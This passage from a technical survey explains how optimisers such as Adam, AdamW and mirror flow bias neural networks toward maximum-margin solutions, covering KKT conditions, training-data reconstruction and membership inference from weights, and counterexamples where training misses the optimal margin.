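Implementations of Adam add a small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For a steady gradient of $10^{-4}$, the update is 0.9999 times the step size, almost the same as in sign descent. For a gradient of $10^{-10}$, it is 0.0099 times the step size and shrinks in proportion to the gradient, as in gradient descent. Because the gradients go to zero, the constant eventually dominates the denominator. Under earlier theorems that include the constant, Adam therefore favours the L2 margin.

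Tsilivis and colleagues observed both phases when they trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to tell 3 from 6 on 100 MNIST digits. After reaching perfect training accuracy, Adam at first raised the margin normalised by the largest absolute weight, as sign descent did. Later that margin fell and the L2 margin slowly rose, but only once the loss was below $10^{-7}$, long after training and test accuracy had settled. The theorem that leaves out the constant therefore describes Adam better in runs of ordinary length, even though the theorem that includes it is correct in the limit. Gronich and Vardi set the constant to $10^{-20}$ in their experiments to make its effect negligible.

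AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. According to Gronich and Vardi, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that the limit points of AdamW are KKT points of a different problem, that of minimising the loss while keeping the largest absolute weight below a bound. A sketch with sign descent explains the bound. At each step, the gradient term moves a weight $w$ by at most $\eta$, and weight decay shrinks it by $\eta\lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. These two changes balance at $|w|=1/\lambda$, so with $\lambda=0.1$ no weight can settle above 10 in absolute value.

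The weights now stay finite. In a homogeneous network, the weights with the lowest loss inside a very large box nearly maximise the margin normalised by the largest absolute weight. Like the corresponding result for a small weight penalty, this holds for a global minimum, whereas Xie and Li's theorem is about KKT points.

### Mirror flow

Mirror flow adjusts how fast each weight moves according to its present size. It follows

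$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\theta)=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$$

for a strictly convex function $R$, called the potential. With $R=\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ this is gradient flow. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study two other families, both with a parameter $\lambda$ that here has nothing to do with weight decay:

- The hyperbolic entropy multiplies the gradient of weight $\theta_i$ by $\sqrt{\theta_i^2+\lambda}$. Large weights move faster, so a few can pull ahead of the rest.
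- A smoothed power of order $p$ divides the gradient by $(p-1)|\theta_i|^{p-2}+\lambda$. For $p>2$, large weights move more slowly and small ones catch up.

In both cases the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of a minimum-norm problem. The shape of the potential at very large weights determines the norm. For the hyperbolic entropy it is the sum of absolute weights, and for the smoothed power it is the $p$-norm, $(\sum_i |\theta_i|^p)^{1/p}$.

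Jacobs and Montúfar trained two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons on 200 points labelled by a teacher network with three neurons. They increased the step size as the loss fell and stopped at a loss of $10^{-50}$. The table gives the average margins over six runs.

| Method | Sum of absolute weights | L2 norm | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic entropy | **0.0000331** | 0.000276 | 0.00046 |
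| Gradient descent | 0.0000018 | **0.000294** | 0.00134 |
| Smoothed power, $p=3$ | 0.0000012 | 0.000291 | **0.00176** |

The L2 margins differ by only about 6%, but the margins in the first column differ by a factor of 28. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights in a few neurons close to the teacher's, while the other two methods used many more neurons. The L2 norm hardly distinguishes these networks because splitting a ReLU neuron into several copies doesn't change the norm. A nearly maximal L2 margin is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons a ReLU network uses.

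The parameter $\lambda$ doesn't affect the limit, but a large $\lambda$ can make training take impractically long to approach it. While all weights are well below $\sqrt\lambda$, the factor $\sqrt{\theta_i^2+\lambda}$ is almost constant and the hyperbolic entropy acts like gradient descent. Since weights grow only like a power of $\log t$, this phase can last exponentially long in the number of weights. For the smoothed power with $p=3$ and $\lambda=10$, training without the growing step size brought the 3-norm margin to 0.00080 after 1,000 passes through the data, 0.00121 after 10,000 and 0.00139 after 100,000, and the neurons still looked like those of gradient descent.

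On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer convolutional network without normalisation layers reached 81.96% validation accuracy with the hyperbolic entropy and 81.26% with gradient descent. This difference is less than twice the spread of 0.41 points over three runs. Jacobs and Montúfar chose the best of several settings for each method, and gradient descent diverged at the larger of the two learning rates they tried. The difference was clearer under pruning, where the network trained with the hyperbolic entropy kept its accuracy after losing more of its small weights.

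### Networks that scale only approximately

An exactly homogeneous network of order $L$ satisfies $\theta\cdot\nabla\Phi=L\,\Phi$ by Euler's theorem. Cai and colleagues call a network near-homogeneous of order $L$ if the two sides of this equation differ by at most a polynomial in $\|\theta\|$ of degree $L-1$. The output and its gradient must also grow no faster than in a homogeneous network.

The network $\Phi=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)+b$, with output bias $b$, is a simple example of near-homogeneity of order 2. Here $\theta\cdot\nabla\Phi=2a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)+b$, which differs from $2\Phi$ by $b$, and $|b|\le\|\theta\|$.

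Every near-homogeneous network has a homogeneous counterpart,

$$\Phi_H(\theta;x)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{\Phi(r\theta;x)}{r^L}.$$

In the example it is $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, without the bias. Cai and colleagues bound the difference between $\Phi$ and $\Phi_H$ by a polynomial $A(\|\theta\|)$ of degree at most $L-1$, and subtract it from the smoothed margin:

$$\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)-A(\|\theta\|)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

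This modified margin rises throughout gradient flow once the total loss is below $e^{-A(\|\theta\|)}$, which is a stricter requirement than a loss below 1. In the example, $A(\|\theta\|)=\|\theta\|$. When the parameters of the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5$ are scaled by $c$, its margin on the input 1 is $c^2-0.5c$ and its parameter norm is $1.5c$. The network classifies that input correctly once $c$ exceeds 0.5, but if the input is the only training example, the theorem applies only once $c$ exceeds 2. At $c=10$ the normalised margin is 0.42 and the modified margin is 0.36, and the difference shrinks toward zero as $c$ grows.

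The limit of training then solves, to first order, the minimum-norm problem for $\Phi_H$. The bias adds to the norm without affecting $\Phi_H$, so its share of the weights must go to zero. This happens very slowly in the example, where $b$ grows like the logarithm of $a$ when $a$ and $w$ are equal and positive.

Residual connections disappear from the counterpart for the same reason. A block that computes $x+V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ has the counterpart $V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, because multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the second term by $c^2$ and does not change the first. Cai and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 without its normalisation layers is near-homogeneous of order 50, and that the counterpart of a network is the composition of its blocks' counterparts. The margin problem for a residual network is therefore that of the same network without residual connections, and it describes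 weights so large that those connections no longer matter. At order 50 the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/50}$, so doubling it requires raising the training time to roughly the $10^{15}$th power.

Smooth activations such as GELU approach ReLU for large inputs, so the counterpart $\Phi_H$ of a network that uses them is a ReLU network. The theorem on KKT points makes an assumption about gradients that requires $\Phi_H$ to be continuously differentiable away from zero weights, which a ReLU network is not. So for ordinary GELU networks, Cai and colleagues prove that the modified margin grows and the direction converges, but not that the limit is a KKT point.

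If the homogeneous counterpart of a near-homogeneous network can separate the data, then scaling up the network's weights far enough in the right direction meets the stricter loss condition. This doesn't show that training finds such weights, but Cai and colleagues prove that it does for one two-layer network with residual connections, on symmetric, linearly separable data.

### Normalisation layers and attention

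Cai and colleagues believe that a broader definition could include normalisation layers and softmax attention, but they leave this to future work.

The order is 0 for weights just before a normalisation layer, so by Euler's theorem the gradient is perpendicular to them and gradient flow never changes their norm. The logits can grow only through later weights, such as the last layer and the scale factors that many normalisation layers learn. Kunin and colleagues developed a theory for networks in which different weights scale with different exponents, and it covers normalisation layers as long as the activations are homogeneous. They found that the resulting minimum-norm problem includes the norm of only some of the weights.

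Softmax attention is harder to analyse because scaling the weights changes what the network computes. An attention layer compares a query with a key for each token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the resulting scores into proportions with a softmax. Scores of 1 and 0 give proportions of 73% and 27%. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and keys multiplies the scores by four, which changes the proportions to 98% and 2%. Knowing the limit direction of the weights is therefore not enough to determine the predictions. Linear attention and attention with ReLU in place of the softmax do fit the definition of Cai and colleagues. The known results for softmax attention are about much smaller models. Jacobs and Montúfar cite one for a single layer, where the margin concerns which tokens the layer selects.

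### Sequences of different lengths

Models that process text reuse the same weights at every token, so the order of the network can depend on the example. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) studies this in linear models. A linear state space model keeps a hidden state, multiplies it by $A$ at each token, adds $B$ times the token, and reads the output through $C$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are single numbers, one token $x_1$ gives the output $CBx_1$, which has order 2. Three tokens give $CA^2Bx_1+CABx_2+CBx_3$, whose leading term has order 4.

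The margins of the shorter and longer examples grow like different powers of the norm, so no single power can normalise both. If all three weights equal 10, the leading term is 100 times the input for the shorter example and 10,000 times the input for the longer one, which therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient of an exponential loss. Katzhendler and colleagues prove that the limit direction is a KKT point of a problem in which only the examples with the slowest-growing margins must reach a margin of 1, while the others need only be classified correctly. When longer sequences have a higher order, the shorter ones determine the classifier. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the direction converges and that each margin grows like a definite power of the norm. That power can be lower than the formula suggests, because the leading terms may cancel in the limit direction.

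### Several correct continuations

Language-model pretraining breaks a more basic assumption, that the training data are separable. The model predicts each token from the preceding context, and the same context can have different continuations in the training text. The first token of a document is the clearest case, since every document starts from the same empty context. If one document starts with "The" and another with "In", no weights can give both examples a positive margin, because each token's logit would have to be larger than the other's.

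If the same context appears twice in the training text with different continuations, the two occurrences add at least $2\log2\approx1.39$ to the total cross-entropy loss. The minimum occurs when the model gives each continuation a probability of one half. Lyu and Li's theorem applies only once the total loss falls below $\log 2\approx0.69$, so a single such pair prevents training from ever meeting the theorem's condition.

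The argument still partly applies to tokens that never follow a given context. Suppose a context precedes "mat" three times, "sofa" once and "stone" never. The loss is lowest when the logit of "mat" exceeds that of "sofa" by $\log3\approx1.10$, a finite difference set by the frequencies. But the loss keeps decreasing as the logit of "stone" falls further below the other two, and the remaining possible decrease shrinks exponentially with the gap. This gap therefore behaves like a margin in separable data.

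Thrampoulidis (2024), as Katzhendler and colleagues note, studied the implicit bias of next-token prediction in linear models, with cross-entropy loss and sequences of fixed length. If the context representations are fixed, the weights can grow without bound only in directions that give all the observed continuations of a context equal logits, because growing differences between those logits would pull the predicted probabilities away from the observed frequencies. The counterpart of the support vector machine is the weight matrix with the smallest norm that gives the observed continuations of each context equal logits and every unobserved token a logit at least 1 lower. If no such matrix exists, the margin argument doesn't apply. If one does, the margin only separates observed tokens from unobserved ones, and the observed frequencies determine the relative probabilities of the observed ones.

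## What the end point of training must satisfy, and why it may not have the largest margin

Under the conditions of the previous sections, gradient flow drives the weights of a homogeneous network toward the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem, which asks for the shortest weights that keep every margin $m_n(\theta)$ at 1 or more. Weights $\theta$ are a KKT point if each training example has a number $\lambda_n$, called its multiplier, such that

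$$\theta=\sum_n\lambda_n\nabla m_n(\theta),\qquad m_n(\theta)\ge1,\qquad \lambda_n\ge0,\qquad \lambda_n\,(m_n(\theta)-1)=0.$$

The first equation, called stationarity, makes the weights a non-negative combination of the gradients of the margins. The last equation forces the multiplier to zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1, so only support vectors contribute.

In the two-example linear problem, the gradients of the margins are the inputs (2,0) and (0,1). The solution $(\tfrac12,1)$ equals $\tfrac14(2,0)+1(0,1)$, so the multipliers are 1/4 and 1. The extra example at (3,3) would have multiplier zero.

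With several classes, each example has one multiplier for every rival class. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the definition allows any slope between 0 and 1 there.

### What the conditions imply about the weights

All four conditions still hold after removing every example with a zero multiplier, so the weights are also a KKT point for the support vectors alone. Training on only the support vectors could still produce different weights, because a deep network's problem can have many KKT points. The conditions also do not guarantee that there are few support vectors.

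The sum of the multipliers is determined by $\|\theta\|^2$ and $L$. Taking the inner product of the stationarity equation with $\theta$ and applying Euler's theorem gives $\|\theta\|^2=L\sum_n\lambda_n m_n=L\sum_n\lambda_n$, since $m_n=1$ wherever $\lambda_n$ is nonzero. In the linear example both sides are 1.25.

For a two-layer network $\Phi=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$ with two classes, stationarity reads

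$$w_j=v_j\sum_n\lambda_n y_n s_{nj}\,x_n,\qquad v_j=\sum_n\lambda_n y_n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x_n),$$

where $s_{nj}$ is the slope of the ReLU, 1 if example $n$ activates neuron $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each neuron's input weights are thus a combination of the support vectors that activate it. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, every neuron gives it a weight of zero.

If we take the inner product of the first equation with $w_j$ and compare the result with the second, we get $\|w_j\|^2=v_j^2$, so each neuron's input and output weights have equal norm. The same holds for every hidden neuron in a deeper bias-free, fully connected ReLU network. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by $c>0$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ changes no margin, so for each margin, the two groups of weights have the same inner product with their parts of the gradient. By stationarity, each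 group's squared norm is a sum of these inner products with the same coefficients, so the two norms are equal. Summing the squared norms over the neurons in each hidden layer shows that all the layers have equal norms too.

However, balance is poor evidence for the margin theory. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) uses a 2018 result by Du, Hu and Lee that gradient flow never changes the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's input and output weights. If a neuron's squared norms start at 4 and 1, their difference stays at 3, so when they reach 103 and 100, the norms themselves differ by only 1.5%. The difference stays fixed under any differentiable loss, including losses that don't lead to a large margin.

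### Recovering training images from the weights

If the stationarity equation holds, someone who has only the weights can try to solve it for the training data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* for networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons each. One network sorted 500 MNIST digits into odd and even, and another sorted 500 CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles. To stay close to the theorem's assumptions, they allowed biases only in the first layer, computed each step from all 500 images, and trained for a million steps, until the loss was below $10^{-6}$. Test accuracy was 88.0% on the digits and 77.6% on the photographs.

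To reconstruct the images, they started from 1,000 candidates of random noise, half with each label, and gave each candidate a multiplier. They then adjusted the candidates and multipliers to reduce

$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\nabla\Phi(\theta;x_i)\Big\|^2,$$

with penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the permitted range. They left out the two conditions that involve the margin, because the weights have converged only in direction and their scale is arbitrary. For the photographs, the equation gives about 4.1 million constraints, one for each weight, on about 3.1 million unknowns.

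Haim and colleagues repeated the search 100 times with different settings and compared the resulting 100,000 candidates with the real training images. Many candidates remained noise, but dozens were slightly noisy copies of individual training images. Looking directly at the first layer was much less informative, since the weights of at most three or four neurons resembled a training image.

The theory also predicts that images far from the margin should not be recoverable, because their multipliers are zero and they drop out of the equation. Haim and colleagues scored each reconstruction by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The good reconstructions, with scores above 0.4, came from images on the margin. Training longer and starting with smaller first-layer weights both improved the results, which would be expected if these changes brought the weights closer to a KKT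 point. A network with biases in all its hidden layers, which the theorem doesn't cover, also gave good reconstructions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes.

Successful reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the margin is large. Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding up gradients of individual examples, so the total change may resemble a combination of such gradients under other losses too. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation to reconstruct images from networks trained on squared error, where the weights settle at finite values and no margin grows. The link between reconstruction quality and closeness to the margin therefore supports the theory more specifically than the reconstructions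 themselves do.

### Identifying training examples by their multipliers

*ImpMIA* starts with a pool of known images, some of which a network was trained on, and solves only for the multipliers. It computes the gradient of each image's margin and finds the multipliers that make the weighted sum of these gradients best match the network's weights. Images from the training set should get larger multipliers.

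The test used ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 25,000 images, and pools of 80,000. With the threshold set so high that no outside image passed it, the method identified 1.41% of the training images on CIFAR-10, or about 350 images. The figures were 5.26% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 2.47% on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. LiRA, a leading method that trains many reference models for comparison, identified 0.17%, 2.36% and 0.66%, respectively. But its reference models used different training settings and a different mix of data from the target model. When the settings and data mix matched, LiRA did better on CINIC-10, with 5.03% against 2.28%.

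The coefficients did less well at ranking the whole pool. On CIFAR-10, a random training image had a larger coefficient than a random outside image 81% of the time, and ranking images by the size of their loss gradient did equally well. A low detection rate is compatible with the theory, because if few images are support vectors, most have a coefficient of zero. But ResNet-18 has normalisation layers and residual connections. These networks were also trained with weight decay, which leads to an equation of the same form without a maximum-margin argument. The experiment shows that the coefficients carry information about the training set in realistic networks, but it can't show that those networks are near a KKT point of the margin problem.

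### Different training sets can explain the same weights

Haim and colleagues noted that their equation was not guaranteed to have a unique solution. In a linear model the solution is not unique. For example, the weights $(\tfrac12,1)$ come from the inputs (2,0) and (0,1) with multipliers 1/4 and 1, but a single input at (0.4, 0.8) with multiplier 1.25 gives the same weights and also has a margin of 1.

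In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how this depends on the activation function in two-layer networks. If the hidden neurons are linear, the KKT equations depend on the data only through the weighted sum $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$. If the neurons square their input, the equations depend only on the matrix $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_nx_n^\top$. With cubes or higher powers, the equations almost always determine the support vectors, provided these have length one and are linearly independent, and the network is wide enough. For cubes, the width condition requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for inputs with $d$ coordinates. That is 307,720 neurons for MNIST images, far more than the 1,000 per layer that Haim and colleagues used, though the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

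ReLU networks have the same ambiguity as linear models wherever no neuron switches on or off. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a two-layer ReLU network, two support vectors with the same label that activate the same neurons can be merged into one. If their multipliers are 1 and 3, a single example at $\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac34x_2$ with multiplier 4 makes the same contribution to the weights. One example can be split into two in the same way.

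When the training inputs don't span the whole input space, the split examples can be arbitrarily far from the originals. Each neuron's input weights are a combination of training inputs, so any direction $\nu$ perpendicular to all the inputs is also perpendicular to the weights, and moving an example along $\nu$ doesn't affect any neuron. Replacing each $x_n$ with two examples, $x_n+\alpha\nu$ and $x_n-\alpha\nu$, gives a new training set that satisfies all the KKT conditions for every $\alpha$, with every example on the margin. MNIST has such directions because some of its pixels are always black.

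Refael and colleagues tested whether a search would end up at these false solutions. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and started the candidates on spheres of various radii. The final objective was almost the same in every run, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved further from 1. They also attacked a network equivalent to one trained on CIFAR-10 images with every pixel value shifted by a constant. With a shift of 0.5 the reconstructions only vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as the merging result predicts.

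Refael and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is unreliable without prior knowledge, such as the range of the pixel values. This limits the attack but doesn't contradict the margin theory, because their proofs assume the weights satisfy the KKT conditions, exactly or approximately. They also argue that further training makes a network safer, because examples can be split further as the weights approach a KKT point. Haim and colleagues, however, observed that further training improved reconstruction. Both can be true, because a search that starts at the right scale may find the real images even when distant false solutions exist.

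### When a KKT point has the largest margin

For a linear model, every KKT point has the largest margin because the minimum-norm problem is convex. The problem is generally not convex for a deep network, so a KKT point may not have the largest margin, just as a point with zero gradient may be a saddle point rather than a minimum.

Vardi and colleagues studied which architectures guarantee that the limit of gradient flow is an optimum. A global optimum has the largest possible normalised margin, while a local optimum has a margin at least as large as that of any nearby weights. The table shows which kind of optimum they could guarantee for bias-free networks. "Neither" means that they found a dataset and a starting point for which the limit is not even a local optimum.

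| Architecture and condition | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two or more layers | Global | Neither |
| Two layers, connections may be missing | Neither | Neither |
| Two layers, connections may be missing, no hidden neuron has all-zero input weights in the limit | Global | Neither |
| Two layers, connections may be missing, every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example | Global | Local |
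| Two layers with shared weights (as in convolution), nonzero inputs to all neurons | Neither | Neither |
| Three or more layers, connections may be missing, nonzero inputs to all neurons | Neither | Neither |

Training can miss the maximum-margin solution even in a small linear network with missing connections. Suppose the first of two hidden neurons receives only the first input coordinate, the second receives only the second, and the only training example is (1,2) with label +1. If both weights of the second neuron start at zero, their gradients stay at zero, so training uses only the first coordinate. Scaled to a margin of 1, the limit has a squared norm of 2, although using only the second coordinate would achieve the same margin with a squared norm of 1. Requiring nonzero weights for every neuron excludes this case.

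With three layers, that condition no longer helps. Take the example (1,1) and start all six weights at 1. By symmetry, the two coordinates grow together, and the limit has a squared norm of about 3.78. A network that uses only one coordinate achieves the same margin with a squared norm of 3. Even an arbitrarily small departure from the symmetric solution reduces the norm if the weights are adjusted correctly. The counterexample for shared weights also relies on a symmetric start, and Vardi and colleagues don't estimate how likely a random start is to lead to either limit.

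### The simplest ReLU counterexample

Training a fully connected ReLU network from a random start can miss the optimum. Vardi and colleagues use two hidden neurons and two training examples, $x_1=(1,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label +1. Suppose both examples activate the first neuron, whose output weight is positive, and neither activates the second.

The second neuron then outputs zero on both examples and receives no gradient, so its weights never change. The first neuron has to fit both examples. Its input weights grow in the second coordinate, where the examples agree, while the first coordinate stays bounded because the examples pull it in opposite directions. As the norm grows, the second neuron's share of it goes to zero. Scaled to a margin of 1, the limit is

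$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0.$$

Both outputs are $2\cdot2\cdot\tfrac14=1$, and the squared norm is 8. With both multipliers equal to 2, stationarity holds: $v_1(2x_1+2x_2)=2\,(0,1)=(0,2)$. The multipliers sum to 4, half the squared norm, as homogeneity of order 2 requires.

Now adjust the weights slightly:

$$w_1=(0.01,\,1.96),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(-0.2,\,0),\quad v_2=0.2.$$

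The first neuron contributes 1 on $x_1$ and 0.96 on $x_2$. The second contributes 0 on $x_1$ and 0.04 on $x_2$. Both margins are still 1, but the squared norm has fallen to 7.92. Vardi and colleagues show that such improvements exist arbitrarily close to the limit, so the limit is not a local optimum.

The best solution gives each example its own neuron, with input weights pointing toward that example. Its squared norm is $16/\sqrt{17}\approx3.88$, so its normalised margin is 0.258, about twice the 0.125 that training reaches. The ratio of the two margins grows without limit as the two inputs approach opposite directions. For the inputs $(1,h)$ and $(-1,h)$ with small $h$, it is $\sqrt{1+h^2}/(2h)$, which is about 50 at $h=0.01$.

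The failure survives small changes to the inputs and occurs in about 0.6% of random starts. A neuron with a random weight direction is active on both examples about 7.8% of the time and on neither equally often. The 0.6% figure also accounts for the sign of the output weight and for either neuron taking either role. Wider networks are much less likely to fail in this particular way, because 84% of random neurons are active on exactly one of the two examples.

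A second counterexample has no dead neurons. It uses the inputs (0,1), (1,0), (0,−1) and (−1,0), all with label +1, and starts four neurons pointing exactly at one input each. Training preserves these directions, and the limit has a squared norm of 8. But each neuron receives an input of zero from the two neighbouring examples. If the input weights (0,1) are changed to (0.1, 0.9) and the other three neurons are rotated in the same way, each neuron supplies a tenth of the output on one neighbouring example. All the margins stay at 1, and the squared norm falls to 7.28. This is why the positive result for ReLU networks requires nonzero inputs to every neuron.

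### The guarantee for one layer at a time

Vardi and colleagues also ask the weaker question of whether each layer of the limit minimises its own norm, with the other layers held fixed and every margin kept at 1 or more. In a linear network of any depth, with or without missing or shared weights, every layer of the limit is a global optimum of this problem.

The output is linear in the weights of any single layer, so optimising one layer with the others fixed is a convex problem. Its KKT conditions are part of those for the whole network, and in a convex problem they guarantee a global optimum. A point that satisfies the whole network's conditions is therefore optimal in each layer separately, and the norm can be reduced only by changing at least two layers together.

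In a ReLU network, the layer is a local optimum if every training example gives a nonzero input to every neuron in that layer and in the hidden layers above it. Small changes to the layer's weights then don't switch any neuron on or off, so the output is linear in those weights nearby. Larger changes can switch neurons, so the layer need not be a global optimum. If some of these inputs are zero, the layer may not even be a local optimum. The four-neuron example, for instance, can be improved by changing only its first layer.

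The margin in the two-neuron example improves only when both layers change. If only the first layer changes, the second neuron's output weight is still zero, and if only the output layer changes, its input weights are still zero.

### What a KKT point still predicts

Some results about trained networks need only the KKT conditions. Vardi and colleagues list three from 2022: a bound on the test error of two-layer ReLU networks whose input is a single number, a proof that some two-layer ReLU networks end up vulnerable to small changes in their inputs, and the reconstruction of training images. The final normalised margin can't be lower than the smoothed margin was when the loss crossed the threshold.

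The conditions don't determine how many neurons the network uses or what function it computes. In the two-neuron example, the solution with one active neuron and the solution with two are both KKT points. Both have balanced neurons whose input weights are combinations of the same two support vectors, but on the new input (1, −0.5) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.82. Predicting which solution training will reach requires either a proof that training finds the largest margin for that architecture and data, or an analysis of the path the weights take from their starting point.

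## Weights predicted for linear and two-layer networks

For a few architectures, researchers have gone beyond the KKT conditions and identified the solution that training converges to. In each case, that solution is biased toward functions that the architecture can compute with small weights.

### From a norm on weights to a norm on functions

Many settings of the weights compute the same function. Define the cost of a function $f$ as the smallest squared norm of any weights that compute it:

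$$C(f)=\min\{\|\theta\|^2:\ \theta\text{ computes }f\}.$$

The minimum-norm problem is then to find, among the functions that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the one the network can represent with the smallest weight norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out this smallest norm for linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Such a network computes $\beta\cdot x$ for some vector $\beta$, however many layers it has.

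Suppose the input is a single number and $\beta$ is a product of $L$ weights. As with the norms of layers, the sum of the squares of these weights is smallest when they have equal absolute values, and this minimum is $L|\beta|^{2/L}$. The minimum is $\beta^2$ for one weight and $2|\beta|$ for two, so penalising the squares of two weights is equivalent to penalising the absolute value of their product.

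This matters when there are several coefficients, because a penalty on their absolute values favours solutions in which most of them are zero. The table shows the result for three two-layer linear networks trained on the single example (1,2) with label +1. In the diagonal network, each input coordinate has its own hidden neuron.

| Architecture | Cost of $\beta$ | Cheapest $\beta$ with margin 1 |
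|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $2\lVert\beta\rVert$ | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Diagonal | $2(\lvert\beta_1\rvert+\lvert\beta_2\rvert)$ | (0, 0.5) |
| Convolutional | $\sqrt2\,(\lvert\beta_1+\beta_2\rvert+\lvert\beta_1-\beta_2\rvert)$ | (0.33, 0.33) |

All three networks can compute any linear function of two inputs, but their predictions differ on new data. For the input (3,−1), the diagonal network predicts −1 and the other two predict +1.

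The translation from the weight problem to the function problem is exact only for global optima. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that a KKT point of the weight problem may not be optimal or even stationary for the function problem, so each architecture needs its own proof.

### Deep linear networks

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied fully connected linear networks with one output on linearly separable data. They proved that each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix $u_kv_k^\top$, where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are unit vectors. Such a matrix responds only to the part of its input along $v_k$, and its output is always a multiple of $u_k$. Adjacent layers also align: $v_{k+1}$ approaches $u_k$ or $-u_k$, so each layer responds to the direction of the previous layer's output. The product of all the weight matrices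 converges in direction to the support vector machine's solution, as Soudry and colleagues had found for a single-layer model.

Two layers are enough to show why rank one is cheapest. With hidden weights $W$ and output weights $a$, the network computes $\beta=W^\top a$, and

$$\|\beta\|\;\le\;\|W\|_{\text{spectral}}\,\|a\|\;\le\;\|W\|\,\|a\|\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\|W\|^2+\|a\|^2\big).$$

Any weights that compute $\beta$ therefore have a total squared norm of at least $2\|\beta\|$. At this minimum, every inequality becomes an equality, so the output weights must lie along the top left singular vector of $W$ and the two layers must have equal norms. $W$ must also have rank one, because its spectral and L2 norms are equal only in that case.

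The vector $\beta=(3,4)$ has length 5. A single hidden neuron with input weights $(3,4)/\sqrt5$ and output weight $\sqrt5$ represents it with a sum of squared weights of 5 + 5 = 10. Using two neurons that handle one coordinate each raises the sum to 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14. A rank-one solution can have many active neurons and still reach a sum of 10 if their input weights are all parallel.

The proof doesn't use this comparison of costs. Under gradient flow, $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top$ never changes. The last layer is a single row and so has rank one. Apart from a constant left over from the start, the layer below must match it, and so on down the network. For every layer this gives

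$$\|W_k\|^2-\|W_k\|^2_{\text{spectral}}\le D,$$

where $D$ depends only on the starting weights. If $D$ is 10, the strongest direction holds at least 90% of a layer's squared norm when that squared norm is 100, and at least 99% when it is 1,000. The norms grow without bound, so the share approaches 100%, but in a deep network they grow very slowly. A small or balanced start makes $D$ small and brings the layers close to rank one much sooner.

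Rank-one layers are weak evidence of a large margin because, as Ji and Telgarsky prove, they appear under any smooth loss that falls steadily to zero and is unbounded for badly wrong answers. Only convergence to the support vector machine's direction requires the exponential or logistic loss and support vectors that span the same space as the data.

The initial weights must also give a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of the zero function. Otherwise training can fail. For example, if a two-layer network with a one-dimensional input starts with output weights exactly opposite to its hidden weights, and the correct output is positive, the two stay opposite and the loss never falls below that of the zero function. For gradient descent, the theorem also requires step sizes that shrink as the weight norms grow. With the logistic loss, three layers and norms near 10, its formula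 gives a step size of about 1/225,000.

With a single output, depth doesn't change the predicted function, because the smallest squared weight norm that can produce $\beta$, $L\|\beta\|^{2/L}$, always rises with $\|\beta\|$. Depth can change the function when the network has several outputs and $\beta$ becomes a matrix. A single layer favours a small L2 norm, which doesn't encourage low rank. According to Gunasekar and colleagues, earlier results on matrix problems imply that two layers instead favour a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which does encourage low rank.

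Ji and Telgarsky also looked for alignment in a standard AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the spectral norm divided by the L2 norm for each of its three fully connected layers. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix. The measured ratios were well above their smallest possible values of 0.031, 0.016 and 0.32. Exceeding these minimums is weak evidence of alignment, because even a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has a ratio of about 0.031, twice the minimum for its size. Ji and Telgarsky call the experiment preliminary and the alignment a reduced form of what the theorem describes. The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU activations or ten outputs, and this network has both.

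### Linear convolutional networks

Gunasekar and colleagues analysed convolutions on a one-dimensional signal of $D$ numbers. Each filter is as long as the signal and wraps around at the signal's ends, and a fully connected layer produces the output.

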